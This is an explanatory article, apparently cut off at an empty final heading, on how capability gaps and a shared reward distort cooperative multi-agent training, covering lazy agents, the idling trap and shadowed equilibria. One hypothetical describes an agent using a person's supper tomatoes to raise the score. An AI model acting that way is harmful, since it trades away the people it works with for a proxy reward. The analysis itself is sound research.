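# How capability gaps between cooperating agents distort training on a shared reward

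## What does it mean for unequal agents to share one reward?

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn to do a task together from a single score, the shared reward. The agents may be characters in a video game, robots in a warehouse or language models working on one problem. They often differ in ability, as when one is faster, sees more or knows more than another. The score doesn't show how much each agent contributed, and training can leave the weaker agent with nothing to do, or raise the team's score while making the weaker agent worse off. Whether that is a fault depends on what the designers wanted from the team, and showing that the difference in ability caused it is harder than it looks.

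### From one agent to several

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. The agent's *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Its *return* is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward, usually with a discount on later ones. An untrained agent has no idea which actions pay, so it has to try actions whose results it cannot predict, and this is *exploration*. Many current systems learn by *policy gradient*: they adjust the parameters θ of the policy so that actions followed by high returns become more probable. "High" needs a point of comparison, a baseline b, which is commonly an estimate of the return to expect from that state. The return minus the baseline is the *advantage*. Kapoor (2018),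 in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives the direction of the update as

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · (Gₜ − b) ]

where J is the expected return, aₜ and sₜ are the action and state at step t, and Gₜ is the return from there on. An action with a positive advantage becomes more likely. Nothing in the formula depends on why the return was high. With one agent that does little harm, because luck averages out over many trials. With two, the return may be high because of what the other one did.

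The usual model for several agents is the Markov game. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions Aᵢ for each agent i, a transition function that gives the probability of the next state once everyone has acted, and a reward function Rᵢ for each agent. The game is fully cooperative when the reward functions are identical, which for two agents means R₁ = R₂ = R. Only the rewards have to match, so the agents may have different action sets, and the environment may respond differently to the same action from different agents. Since all agents receive the same return, the best joint policy is the one with the highest expected return, however it divides the work. By this definition, a policy under which both agents work and a policy under which only one does are equally good if their expected returns are equal.

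Agents rarely observe the full state of their environment. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that in a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), each agent acts only on its own local observations while the team receives a joint reward. A simulator or a central trainer may have access to the full state during training, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the agents may have to act without it afterwards.

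### Two cooks paid by the soup

Much of the research uses a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. In the version built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), two cooks move about a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup served gives both cooks 20 points.

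Suppose the strong cook serves eight soups in an episode and the weak cook two. Under a shared reward each receives 200 points. Under an individual reward, which pays each cook for the soups it serves itself, the strong cook gets 160 and the weak one 40. Now suppose the weak cook stands still and the strong one serves all ten. The shared reward is again 200 apiece. (Some experimenters divide the score by the number of agents instead of giving it to each in full. That changes the scale and leaves the incentives alone.)

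Individual rewards would give the weak cook a reason to move, but a cook who hands over an onion would get nothing for it. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) tested a similar scheme in Forced Coordination, a layout where a counter divides the kitchen and one cook must supply the ingredients that the other puts in the pot. They kept the reward for soup equally split and varied only who received the small bonuses for intermediate steps, such as placing an onion. When the cooks shared the bonuses, trained pairs averaged 65.6 points per episode. When each bonus went to the cook who performed the step, the average was 0.4 because the supplier stopped supplying ingredients, even though the bonus for each step was unchanged. There were only five training runs per condition and the shared runs varied a good deal, but the return fell in every one.

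A shared reward gives agents an incentive to help each other. Du and colleagues make a similar point with football, where a personal bonus for each goal gives a player a reason to shoot when a pass would be better for the team.

A team's results can also be combined into a single reward in more than one way. *s³* (2026) trains teams of language models on a reward that is zero if the team fails and, if it succeeds, one minus a penalty of up to 0.25 for the amount of text the team generated. The team succeeds if at least one agent reaches the right answer. If four agents all use their full allowance of text and all answer correctly, the team receives 0.75. If one agent uses its full allowance and solves the problem while the other three write nothing, the team receives about 0.94. Averaging correctness over the agents would lower the reward in the second case, because three agents gave no answer.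 *s³* rejects averaging because averaging rewards each agent for being right itself, which encourages the agents to work separately and then argue toward a consensus.

### Ways of being unequal

A capability gap is a difference in how well two agents could do the task. The agents may differ in skill, speed, information or available actions, and language models may also differ in size.

Level-Based Foraging, another common test, represents skill as a single number. Agents and food items have levels, and as *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) describes the game, a group can collect an item only if its members' levels add up to at least the item's. If one agent has level 0.6 and the other 0.3, the stronger agent can collect an item of level 0.5 alone, and its partner is dispensable. With the same gap between the agents, an item of level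 0.8 makes the task one of *required cooperation*, meaning that nobody can finish it unless every member takes part. *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters* (2019) adds a gap in information to this game by giving each agent a cone of vision with its own radius and angle.

The simplest capability gap is in speed, as when one cook covers two tiles in the time the other covers one. In Forced Coordination, the cooks differ in the actions available to them, since only one can reach the pots. Agents that start out identical can also acquire a gap. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trains a "CEO" agent and up to eight specialists on one collective reward. All run on the same language model weights, but the CEO can decide which tools each specialist may use.

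Model size, the number of adjustable parameters, is only a rough measure of ability. In *Evolve Together, Fall into Place*, Hwang, Choi and Lee (2026) build teams from a weak and a strong model of one family. Going by their names, the models have 30 and 35 billion parameters, so size probably explains little of the difference in their ability. *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares ability more directly, using the ratio of two models' performance at a given point in training. Even such a ratio applies only to a particular job. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need web research, Hwang and colleagues found that an otherwise weak team scored 48.3 with the strong model in the web-browsing role and at most 28.3 with it in another role.

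A capability gap means that one agent is weaker than another, but agents can also differ without either being weaker. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the differences between agents into five formal kinds: what an agent observes, how the environment changes the agent's own state, how the agent changes everything else, what reward it receives, and how it acts on what it observes. A shared reward rules out a difference in reward. Gaps in information and in available actions fit the list, but two cooks who circle the kitchen in opposite directions also count as different, though neither is weaker.

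### Carrying, sidelining and exploitation

*Carrying* means that the stronger agent does nearly all the work and the weaker one shares the reward. In a kitchen without a dividing counter, the strong cook can fetch the onions, fill the dishes and serve the soup while the other stands in a corner and still receives 20 points per delivery. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a team can score about as well as one whose members pass onions to each other, so carrying can't be detected from the score. A designer can prevent carrying by forcing both agents to contribute. In *Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025), a "senior" and a "junior" model write one solution together, and a coin toss decides which of them supplies the next word or sentence.

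In *sidelining*, the weaker partner tries to contribute, but the stronger agent ignores, overrides or blocks it. For example, the weak cook leaves an onion on the counter for its partner, and the strong cook walks past it to the dispenser. Or the strong cook stands in front of the only pot. Carroll and colleagues describe a milder version, in which a person is evidently about to pick up a plate and deliver a finished soup. The agent expects the person to act optimally and turn back for an onion, so it heads for a plate too.

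*Exploitation* occurs when the stronger agent raises the shared score by using up something that the weaker agent values but the reward leaves out. The standard kitchen offers few opportunities for this because its dispensers never run empty. Suppose we add a shelf with three tomatoes that the weaker cook, a person, has set aside for supper. If the strong cook uses them to fill an order for tomato soup, both players get 20 points and so gain according to the reward function, even though the person has lost their supper.

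### What counts as a distortion

To call a trained team distorted is to compare it with something, and the studies use four different yardsticks.

One is the best achievable *team return*. Write J(π, π′) for the expected return of a pair of policies, and π_S and π_W for the policies that the strong and the weak agent actually follow. Then

J(π_S, π_W) ≤ max over π of J(π, π_W) ≤ max over π and π′ of J(π, π′)

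The left term is this pair's score, the middle term is the highest score any partner could reach with this weak agent, and the right term is the highest score any pair could reach. The gap between the right and middle terms is the loss from having a weak partner, and retraining the strong agent cannot recover it. Only the gap between the middle and left terms reflects the strong agent's failure to work well with its partner. Carroll and colleagues estimated the middle term by training an agent directly with the simulated human they would test it on. This "gold standard" agent scored lower with the simulated human than agents trained by self-play, that is, with copies of themselves, scored with their copies. A study that compares a mixed team with a self-play pair and attributes the whole shortfall to coordination failure therefore overstates that failure.

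Other studies look at each member's *share of the work*. Biswas and colleagues count the pairs of actions in which one player makes the other's next move possible, such as leaving an onion on the counter that the partner picks up and cooks. Strictly, this measures how much the players rely on each other, since two cooks who each made five soups alone would score zero despite dividing the work equally.

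A shared reward also affects what the weaker agent learns. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes two footballers trained on the team's goals. One becomes the better scorer, and the other learns to avoid taking shots, even though the team may be winning.

Finally, partners can have *goals that the reward leaves out*. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with orders for onion soup and tomato soup, where tomato soup takes many extra moves but the human partner prefers to make it. An agent trained with partners that all maximise the score learns to make onion soup, which is optimal for the score but little help to this person.

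The same team can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose a strong cook makes a soup in 40 steps and a weak one in 200, in a kitchen so narrow that they get in each other's way. In 400 steps, the strong cook alone serves ten soups, for 200 points. If the weak cook joins in, it adds two soups, but the strong cook serves three fewer because of collisions, so the team scores 180. Team return is therefore higher when the weak cook stands still. But the work is then split ten to nothing, which is as unequal as possible, and the weak cook learns little, which will matter when the strong cook is absent. If the weak cook is a person who came to cook, the reward doesn't account for that either.

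Even the conclusion about team return assumes that the weak cook stays weak. If practice cut its time to 80 steps per soup and taught it to keep out of the way, it could add five soups instead of two, and the team could reach 300 points. Idling, though ideal at the cook's current skill, would then leave the team 100 points below what it could earn after that practice.

### Gap or shared reward?

Many teams in which one agent does little consist of equally capable agents, so an idle weak agent beside a busy strong one is not enough to show that the capability gap made it idle. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied two language model agents, one that plans and one that carries out the steps, which share the same weights and differ only in their instructions. Before training, both had a substantial influence on the solution. After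 training on the common outcome, the agent that carries out the steps had become a lazy agent, one that contributes little or nothing although it could learn to, and accuracy on the MATH500 set of mathematics problems had fallen from 75.0 to 74.4 percent. Zhang and colleagues trace part of this to a term in the training formula that favours exchanges with fewer turns. That term does not depend on a capability gap and, strictly speaking, is not part of the shared reward.

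Equal agents may also divide up their roles because the reward favours it. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) analyse this case in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* Suppose two agents each have one unit of effort to divide between two tasks, and the team's reward is the mean of the two task scores. If a task's score is the largest effort either agent puts into it, the pair earns 0.5 when both split their effort evenly and 1 when each specialises in a different task. If the score is the average effort, specialising gains nothing. Neither agent is idle in this model, but it still shows that different behaviour is poor evidence of different ability.

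Training can also create a capability gap between agents that start out equal, and that gap then affects further training. In the football illustration, one player gets better first, perhaps by luck, and the other's learning suffers from then on.

Few experiments vary the capability gap between agents. Hwang and colleagues do so by comparing all-weak, all-strong and mixed teams. They find that in the arrangements that work best, authority moves to the most capable member while most of the others step back. However, their agents revise prompts, skill notes and memories while the model weights stay fixed, so the result bears only indirectly on policy gradients. Urgun and Gungor varied who got the credit but kept the cooks' abilities fixed. Separating the effects of capability gaps and credit assignment would require training both equal and unequal pairs under shared reward and under individual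 reward.

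## Why can a shared reward leave the weaker agent untrained?

A weak agent that shares its reward with a strong one may fail to learn because random variation in the partner's results hides the effect of the weak agent's own actions. More data helps with this problem. The weak agent may also learn, correctly but unhelpfully, that its attempts lower the team's score at its current skill level. In that case, more data only reinforces its learning to do nothing.

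### Noise from a stronger partner

Suppose the weaker agent has a good action and a bad one, and the good one adds 1 to the team's reward. The stronger agent is still exploring and adds either 0 or 10 with equal chance, so its contribution has a standard deviation of 5. The team's reward is then 1 or 11 when the weaker agent takes the good action, and 0 or 10 when it takes the bad one. Subtracting a baseline doesn't help, because that shifts all four numbers by the same amount. The weaker agent has to try each action many times and compare the average rewards.

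Let σ be the standard deviation of the partner's contribution and Δ the difference that the good action makes. After n trials of each action, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A common rough threshold for telling a real effect from luck is two standard errors, which gives

Δ = 2σ√(2/n), and so n = 8(σ/Δ)²

With σ = 5 and Δ = 1, the weaker agent needs 200 trials of each action. If its partner's result had varied only between 0 and 1, σ would be 0.5 and two trials of each would be enough (though at such small numbers the formula is only a guide). The number of trials needed grows with the square of σ/Δ, so learning takes a hundred times as long with a partner whose results vary ten times as widely.

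The stronger agent can learn from the shared reward almost at once, while the weaker agent needs hundreds of rounds. If the stronger agent's good action adds 10 and the weaker agent's result varies between 0 and 1, the formula gives n = 0.02, so a single trial of each action is more than enough. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, use "learnability" for how sensitive an agent's payoff is to its own actions compared with the actions of others. They note that learnability is often low when all agents share one reward. In this example, it is low only for the weaker agent.

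Strictly, the trouble comes from how much the partner's result varies. A partner that reliably adds 10 adds no noise at all, so the noise fades once the stronger agent has settled into a routine. That may be too late for the weaker agent, because agents usually explore less and less as training goes on. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023), in *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, for example, lowered the chance of a random action from 1 to 0.05 over 50,000 episodes. Suppose the strong agent earns 10 except in a share p of rounds, when it experiments and earns nothing, and the weak agent tries its less favoured action in the same share p of rounds. The number of rounds needed to tell the weak agent's two actions apart is then

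4σ² / (Δ² · p(1 − p)) = 4 · 100p(1 − p) / p(1 − p) = 400

whatever the value of p. At p = 0.5 these are the 200 trials of each action from before. At p = 0.05 the partner is much steadier and 20 trials of the neglected action are enough, but it still takes 400 rounds to collect them. A steadier partner speeds things up only if the weaker agent goes on exploring after the stronger one has stopped.

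Larger teams are noisier. Matignon and colleagues point out that if each of n agents explores with probability ε, the chance that at least one is exploring is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.05, that is about 10 percent for two agents and 40 percent for ten. An agent may also mistake a partner's random action for a change of policy and adapt to it, which can disrupt the others' learning in turn.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, raises the same worry about teams of language models. It argues that a single final reward spread over many decisions gives each of them a weak and noisy signal, and that equal credit treats a pivotal message the same as a routine one. *s³* nevertheless assigns the team's advantage to every message, move and stretch of private reasoning. Its baseline comes from other teams' attempts at the same problem,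 which corrects for the problem's difficulty but not for the luck of the agent's own teammates.

Sharing one advantage among all agents slowed learning modestly in a task from *COSAC* (2026). Each agent places a peg in one of four positions in its own row, and the team's reward is a weighted fraction of the correct pegs, so some agents' pegs count for more than others'. Over ten runs, a method that estimated a separate advantage for each agent scored 0.944 on the area under the training curve, a measure of how fast the team learns, while a method with one shared advantage scored 0.892. With random jitter in the placements, the scores were 0.909 and 0.879. The curves show only the whole team's reward, so we can't tell from them whether the agents with the least important pegs learned last.

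There is also evidence that agents can often cope with the noise. Zarov and colleagues cite earlier work on StarCraft benchmarks in which agents trained on the team reward alone, with a standard policy-gradient method, matched methods that used elaborate credit assignment. Those agents shared parameters, however, so anything one agent learned also updated the others' policies. A weak agent with its own network doesn't benefit from its teammates' learning in this way.

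### The idling trap

Now suppose that either agent can finish the task alone. The stronger one succeeds in 90 percent of rounds. The weaker one is untrained and succeeds in 10 percent, and in 5 percent of the rounds in which it makes an attempt it ruins things for both, say by blocking the pot. If it idles, the team succeeds with probability 0.90. If it tries, the team succeeds when the weaker agent does not ruin the round and at least one of the two succeeds:

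0.95 × (1 − 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.8645

If the weaker agent currently tries in half of the rounds, the average reward is about 0.882. Idling then has an advantage of +0.018 and trying an advantage of −0.018, so the policy gradient makes idling more likely. The agent gets less practice, its skill stays near 10 percent, and trying continues to lower the expected reward. Yet if it had practised until it succeeded 90 percent of the time, while still ruining one round in twenty, the team would have reached 0.95 × (1 − 0.10 × 0.10) = 0.9405. Each update correctly reflected the agent's current skill but did not account for how much practice could improve it.

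The general condition is simple. If the strong agent succeeds with probability s, the weak one with probability w, and an attempt by the weak one ruins the round with probability d, then trying beats idling when

w > s·d / ((1 − s)(1 − d))

With s = 0.9 and d = 0.05 the threshold is 47 percent. The weaker agent would have to improve from 10 percent to 47 percent while its attempts were, on average, costing the team. The size of the gap matters a great deal here:

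| Strong agent's success rate | Weak agent idles | Weak agent tries, untrained (10%) | Weak agent tries, trained (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5000 | 0.5225 | 0.9025 |
| 90% | 0.9000 | 0.8645 | 0.9405 |
| 95% | 0.9500 | 0.9073 | 0.9453 |

If its partner is mediocre, the weaker agent gets more reward by trying than by idling from the start of training. When the partner succeeds 95 percent of the time, idling is best even after training, so leaving the weaker agent untrained doesn't lower the score. With these numbers, the trap exists only when the strong agent's success rate is between about 66 and 94 percent, where idling is best at first but trying would be best after training.

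This also makes the order of learning important. When both agents succeed 10 percent of the time, the team scores 0.10 if one of them idles and 0.18 if both try, so the reward favours effort from both. Once one agent passes 66 percent while the other is still at 10, the weaker agent's effort no longer raises the team's score. If the weaker agent can't distinguish its own effect on the reward from its partner's during the early period, it can miss the chance to learn while the reward still favours its effort.

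A weaker agent can escape the trap if it gets past 47 percent before the difference between 0.90 and 0.8645 becomes detectable. That difference is small compared with the random variation between single rounds, so by the two-standard-error rule it takes about 660 rounds of each choice to detect. But a strong partner also slows the weaker agent's learning, because a good attempt changes the outcome only in rounds where the partner fails. With a partner at 90 percent, the team succeeds 95 percent of the time when the weaker agent does its part well and 85.5 percent when it does badly, and telling these apart takes 76 trials of each. With a partner at 50 percent, the figures are 95 and 47.5 percent, and about five trials of each are enough. Unlike the noise from exploration, this handicap remains after the strong agent's behavior has stabilized.

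The trap disappears when the task requires cooperation, because a strong agent that can't finish alone has s = 0, which lowers the threshold to zero. In Urgun and Gungor's divided kitchen, for example, no soup gets made if the supplier is idle, so shared credit gave the less independent cook a strong incentive to learn its job.

### The first lazy agents

In an early study of simulated football, *Cooperation and Communication in Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hausknecht (2016) trained two attackers to score without opponents, which one player can do alone. A single controller that ran both players used only one of them. Both took part when they had separate networks that shared some layers, and their performance differed least when they learned from a common memory of past play. With one opponent added, the players scored reasonably often, but each still attacked on its own and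 they never learned to pass.

Sunehag and colleagues named the lazy agent a year later. Their explanation is close to the idling trap. Once one agent has learned a useful policy, the other's exploration gets in its way and lowers the team reward, which discourages the second agent from learning. They built three games for pairs of agents in small mazes, where each agent could see only four squares ahead and two to either side. In Switch, the agents start at opposite ends and each must reach the far side, on some maps through a narrow corridor. In Fetch, they collect items at one end of the map and carry them to the other, earning 3 points per pick-up and 5 per delivery. The best plan is to alternate, so that one agent collects while the other delivers. In Checkers, apples lie behind a wall of lemons. One agent earns the team 10 points for an apple and loses it 10 for a lemon, while the other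 earns and loses only 1, so the second agent should clear the lemons and leave the apples to the first.

With three maps each for Fetch and Switch, there were seven tasks. Sunehag and colleagues compared a central controller for both agents, independent agents that each learned from the team reward, and agents trained by value decomposition, which learns to split the team's expected return into a sum of one part per agent. They ran each design ten times on each task, with 50,000 episodes per run. Value decomposition did much better than both alternatives. The central controller produced inefficient policies with one active agent and one lazy one. Independent agents were hampered by rewards that a teammate had earned out of their view, which they could not connect to anything they had seen.

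Value decomposition did not always prevent a lazy agent. In Fetch with a single corridor, one still appeared unless the two agents shared network weights, probably because a clumsy second player in the only corridor blocks the first. With shared weights and a label identifying each agent's role, the pair learned the task perfectly. But sharing weights caused difficulties in Checkers, where one player's rewards were ten times as large as the other's.

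These results come from old methods on small mazes, and they are now useful mainly as evidence about causes. The players in Fetch are equally capable, yet one of them still became lazy. The paper's abstract attributes the problem to partial observability. Missing information about the partner can't be the whole explanation, though, because the central controller pooled both agents' views and had the same problem.

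### Shadowed equilibria

In the idling trap, the weaker agent rejects a useful activity because it averages over its own clumsy and skilful attempts. Agents can also reject a good action because they average over what the partner does, a problem that Fulda and Ventura (2007) call "action shadowing" in *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*. They study Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of the return from each of its actions and comes to prefer the action with the highest estimate. The reward depends on both agents' actions, but each agent credits it only to its own. Its estimate for each action therefore mixes rewards from rounds when the partner did its part with rewards from rounds when it didn't, so the action needed for the best result can look worse than a mediocre one. Fulda and Ventura expect the problem especially where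 the environment punishes failed attempts to coordinate.

An agent that could see its partners' actions could keep a separate estimate for every combination of actions, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of agents. Matignon and colleagues give the example of seven agents with six actions each. If each agent tracks only its own actions, the group needs 42 estimates per state in total, while a table of all combinations has 6⁷, or 279,936, entries per state.

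They illustrate shadowing with the "climbing game". Two agents each choose a, b or c, and both receive the number in the table:

| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1: c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The highest reward is 11, when both agents play a. But if agent 2 is still choosing at random, agent 1 earns an average of −6.33 with a, −5.67 with b and 1.67 with c, so it learns to play c. Agent 2 then does best by also playing c, which earns 5. Agent 1 can raise the reward to 6 by switching to b, and agent 2 can raise it to 7 by doing the same. They then stay at (b, b) because it is a Nash equilibrium, like (a, a), meaning that neither agent can gain by changing its action alone.

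Matignon and colleagues turn this into a definition. Write U(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for the expected return when agent i follows πᵢ and the others follow π₋ᵢ. An equilibrium π̄ is *shadowed* by a joint policy π̂ if, for some agent i and some policy πᵢ,

U(πᵢ, π̄₋ᵢ) < min over j and πⱼ of U(πⱼ, π̂₋ⱼ)

One agent's mistake at the equilibrium can bring a lower reward than any single agent's mistake at the alternative. If one agent deviates from (a, a), the reward can be −30, while the worst reward when one agent deviates from (c, c) is 0. This means (c, c) shadows the best outcome, (a, a).

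The two players of the climbing game have the same three actions, and here too the problem can arise without a capability gap, though a gap can make it last longer. Suppose agent 2 is weaker and, when it tries to play action a, slips equally often to b and c. Agent 1 then does better with a than with c only if agent 2 succeeds more than 61 percent of the time. If agent 2 succeeds 60 percent of the time, c is the better choice for now. But once agent 1 plays c, agent 2 has no reason to keep practising action a, so the stronger agent's caution leaves the weaker one untrained. If practice would have raised agent 2's success rate to 90 percent, the pair would have earned an average of 8.4 per round with agent 1 playing a.

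One remedy is to use an optimistic learner, which ignores penalties and remembers only the best reward each action has ever brought, on the assumption that its partner will learn to cooperate. Matignon and colleagues report a proof that one such method finds the best joint policy in a deterministic environment, but it can fail in a random one. In one variant of the climbing game, (b, b) gives 14 or 0 with equal chance. An optimist would rank b above a because 14 is more than the 11 from (a, a), although the average for (b, b) is still 7. In the idling example, an optimist would soon see the team succeed both with and without its effort, and would have no reason to prefer working or idling. Matignon and colleagues therefore favour a compromise, "hysteretic" learning, in which bad results lower an agent's estimates more slowly than good results raise them.

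### Detecting lazy agents by cause

Laziness may not show in the team's score, so finding it requires looking at each agent. Pina and colleagues test whether an agent's observations help cause the team's reward. They start from Granger causality, a statistical concept in which one series of numbers causes another if knowing its past improves predictions of the other. Each agent i gets a factor cᵢ that is 1 if its observations cause the reward and 0 otherwise. The agent then learns from cᵢ × r instead of the team reward r, so an agent that had no part in a success gets no reward for it.

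In the first version of the method, the researchers hand-write a test for whether an agent receives credit for a team reward. In their Predator-Prey game, four agents hunt two prey on a 14-by-14 grid, and a catch takes two agents. An agent receives credit for a catch only if a prey was in its field of view just before. In a StarCraft battle, the test is whether an enemy was in sight when the team scored a hit. Over six runs per game, teams trained this way did somewhat better in Predator-Prey than independent learners trained on the plain team reward, and far better in a tree-felling game where most trees need several agents at once.

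These rules are crude because an agent can pass by standing near the prey and doing nothing, or fail even though it drives the prey toward its teammates from out of sight.

The second version trains a neural network to work out the factors from recorded episodes. The network agreed with the crude hand-written rules in 68 percent of cases in Predator-Prey, 67 percent in tree-felling, and 95 and 87 percent in two StarCraft battles. In nearly all of its errors, it credited an agent that the rules would not have credited, and a method that always credited every agent would make only errors of that kind. Pina and colleagues argue that these errors do little harm because the agent still receives the ordinary shared reward.

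The behaviour of the trained agents is better evidence. In a version of StarCraft with five agents against a single enemy, only two of the five independent learners learned to shoot, and the other three roamed about. With the learned test, all five shot. Pina and colleagues expect more laziness in games like this one, where the team can win without some of its members. They add that laziness may matter even if the team wins, because agents that never learned to fight will be no use in a harder battle that needs all five.

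All five agents were equally capable at the start, as in Fetch. *Skill-Aligned Fairness in Multi-Agent Learning for Collaboration in Healthcare* (2025) comes closest to testing the capability gap itself, by comparing teams of three agents with either equal or specialised skills. In an equal-skill team trained with a method called FEN, one agent did 4.33 percent of the work and the busiest did about half. In a specialised team trained with no incentive for fairness, the shares were 33, 37 and 30 percent, so work was divided less evenly in the team without a skill gap. But the two teams also differed in training method, the specialised team succeeded in only 11 percent of episodes, and specialists differ from their colleagues without being weaker. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much worse the imbalance gets when one agent is weaker.

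## When is it best for the team that one agent does most of the work?

A weak agent may stand idle because it fell into the idling trap, or because the team does better without its help. Whether the team does better without it depends largely on how the task combines the agents' efforts.

### How the task combines two efforts

Suppose the stronger agent succeeds at its part with probability p_s and the weaker one, independently, with probability p_w. If either can finish the task alone, the team fails only when both fail, so increasing p_w raises the team's chance of success by 1 − p_s per unit. If both must succeed, the same increase raises that chance by p_s per unit. If the contributions add up, as when each agent picks apples from its own tree, the increase adds the same amount to the team's reward whatever the partner does.

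With p_s = 0.95 and p_w = 0.30, the values are:

| Task | Team's expected result | Value of improving the weaker agent, per unit | Value of improving the stronger agent, per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either can finish | 1 − (1 − p_s)(1 − p_w) = 0.965 | 1 − p_s = 0.05 | 1 − p_w = 0.70 |
| Both must succeed | p_s · p_w = 0.285 | p_s = 0.95 | p_w = 0.30 |
| Contributions add up | p_s + p_w = 1.25 | 1 | 1 |

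When either agent can finish the task, improving the stronger one raises the team's chance of success 14 times as much as improving the weaker one by the same amount. Either agent could guarantee success by becoming perfect, but the stronger one would have to improve by only 0.05, compared with 0.70 for the weaker one. When both must succeed, improving the weaker agent helps about three times as much as improving the stronger one. If both agents learn equally easily, training on a shared reward will therefore tend to widen the gap between them when either can finish the task and narrow it when both must succeed.

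The table leaves out the harm that causes the idling trap, which is that the weaker agent can spoil rounds. In the first task, the weaker agent raises the team's success rate only from 0.95 to 0.965, so it would cancel its contribution by spoiling about 1.6 percent of rounds.

Changing how a task is scored can move it from one row to another. In a kitchen without a dividing counter, either cook can fill a single order alone. But if the score counts every soup served in 400 steps, the second cook's soups add to the total, minus any lost to collisions. In *s³*, where one right answer is enough, a weak member adds little unless it solves problems that the strong one misses.

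### A slower cook can still be worth having

An agent that is worse at everything can still be useful. Suppose a dish needs one item of kind A and one of kind B. The stronger cook makes 10 items an hour of either kind, while the weaker cook makes either 1 A or 4 B. These are some of the ways they could spend an hour:

| Plan | Stronger cook makes | Weaker cook makes | Dishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger cook works alone | 5 A, 5 B | nothing | 5 |
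| Weaker cook makes A | 4.5 A, 5.5 B | 1 A | 5.5 |
| Weaker cook makes B | 7 A, 3 B | 4 B | 7 |
| Both make the same number of items | 4 A | 4 B | 4 |
| Weaker cook makes B, stronger cook loses 40% of its time | 5 A, 1 B | 4 B | 5 |

Economists call the principle *comparative advantage*. To make 4 B, the stronger cook would have to give up 4 A, while the weaker cook would give up only 1. The team therefore loses fewer A when the weaker cook makes B, even though the weaker cook is slower at it. In the best plan, both cooks work the full hour and the stronger cook makes 10 of the 14 items, or 71 percent. The stronger cook thus does most of the work if we count items, but not if we count time. Requiring both cooks to make the same number of items would reduce the output to 4 dishes, fewer than the stronger cook makes alone.

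The last row shows how coordination can cancel the gain. If the stronger cook makes S items an hour and loses a share c of its time to explaining, waiting or stepping aside, and the weaker cook makes b items of kind B, the pair completes (S(1 − c) + b)/2 dishes. The stronger cook alone completes S/2. Working together is better only when

c < b/S

With S = 10 and b = 4, the limit is 40 percent. The limit falls as the gap between the cooks grows. If the stronger cook made 100 items an hour, it would be 4 percent, or 2.4 minutes of each hour. The weaker cook could still add two dishes an hour, but almost any need for coordination would make the team better off leaving that cook idle.

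### Three equal pursuers, one capturer

Unequal roles can also appear between equally capable teammates. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, Grupen, Selman and Lee (2022) trained three pursuers to catch an evader. Every agent always moves at its maximum permitted speed and chooses only its heading. The evader follows a fixed rule that steers it away from the pursuers and, where possible, through the widest gap between them. A capture earns 50 points, and each step without one subtracts 0.1.

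The evader's speed was always 1.0. Over 125,000 training episodes, the researchers lowered the speed of all three pursuers from 1.2 to 0.4. Above 1.0, a pursuer can catch the evader by itself, but at 1.0 or less a straight chase no longer works and the pursuers have to cooperate. After training, the researchers tested the policies at a series of fixed speeds, with 100 trials for each of five training runs.

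Each pursuer received either a shared reward, which was the sum of what the team earned, or an individual reward, which gave it points only for captures it made itself. Pursuers with individual rewards did much worse once their speed fell to 1.0 or below, and did no better than if each had chased the evader on its own. With the shared reward, the team maintained its success rate at speeds as low as 0.5, half the evader's.

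The successful teams divided the work unevenly. At speed 1.0, one agent made most of the captures that were made by a single pursuer, while the other two herded the evader toward it. This division emerged in training from the reward and the demands of the task. The three pursuers were equally fast and had the same reward, so no difference in ability determined which one became the capturer.

A slow capturer could not succeed without the two herders, so they are not lazy, even though a count of captures gives them no credit. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) supports this reading with a measure of how much the pursuers' positions influence one another's movements. In a similar pursuit game, teams that coordinated well exchanged up to 0.375 bits of information per step by this measure, and the exchange increased as the pursuers became slower relative to the evader.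 The dissertation also tests whether an agent is lazy by interfering with its internal estimates, such as where it is or which way a teammate is facing, and measuring how much the team's performance falls. If interfering with an agent's estimates about itself makes little difference, the team wasn't relying on that agent much.

Under the individual reward, only one pursuer ever earned the reward for a capture between speeds of 0.9 and 0.6. Without rewards, the others gradually lost even the direct chase they had learned earlier and could no longer catch the evader. Training had created a capability gap between equal agents without a shared reward. Grupen and colleagues found that captures were unevenly distributed under both rewards, but only the shared-reward team had a working division of labour.

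### The price of an even split

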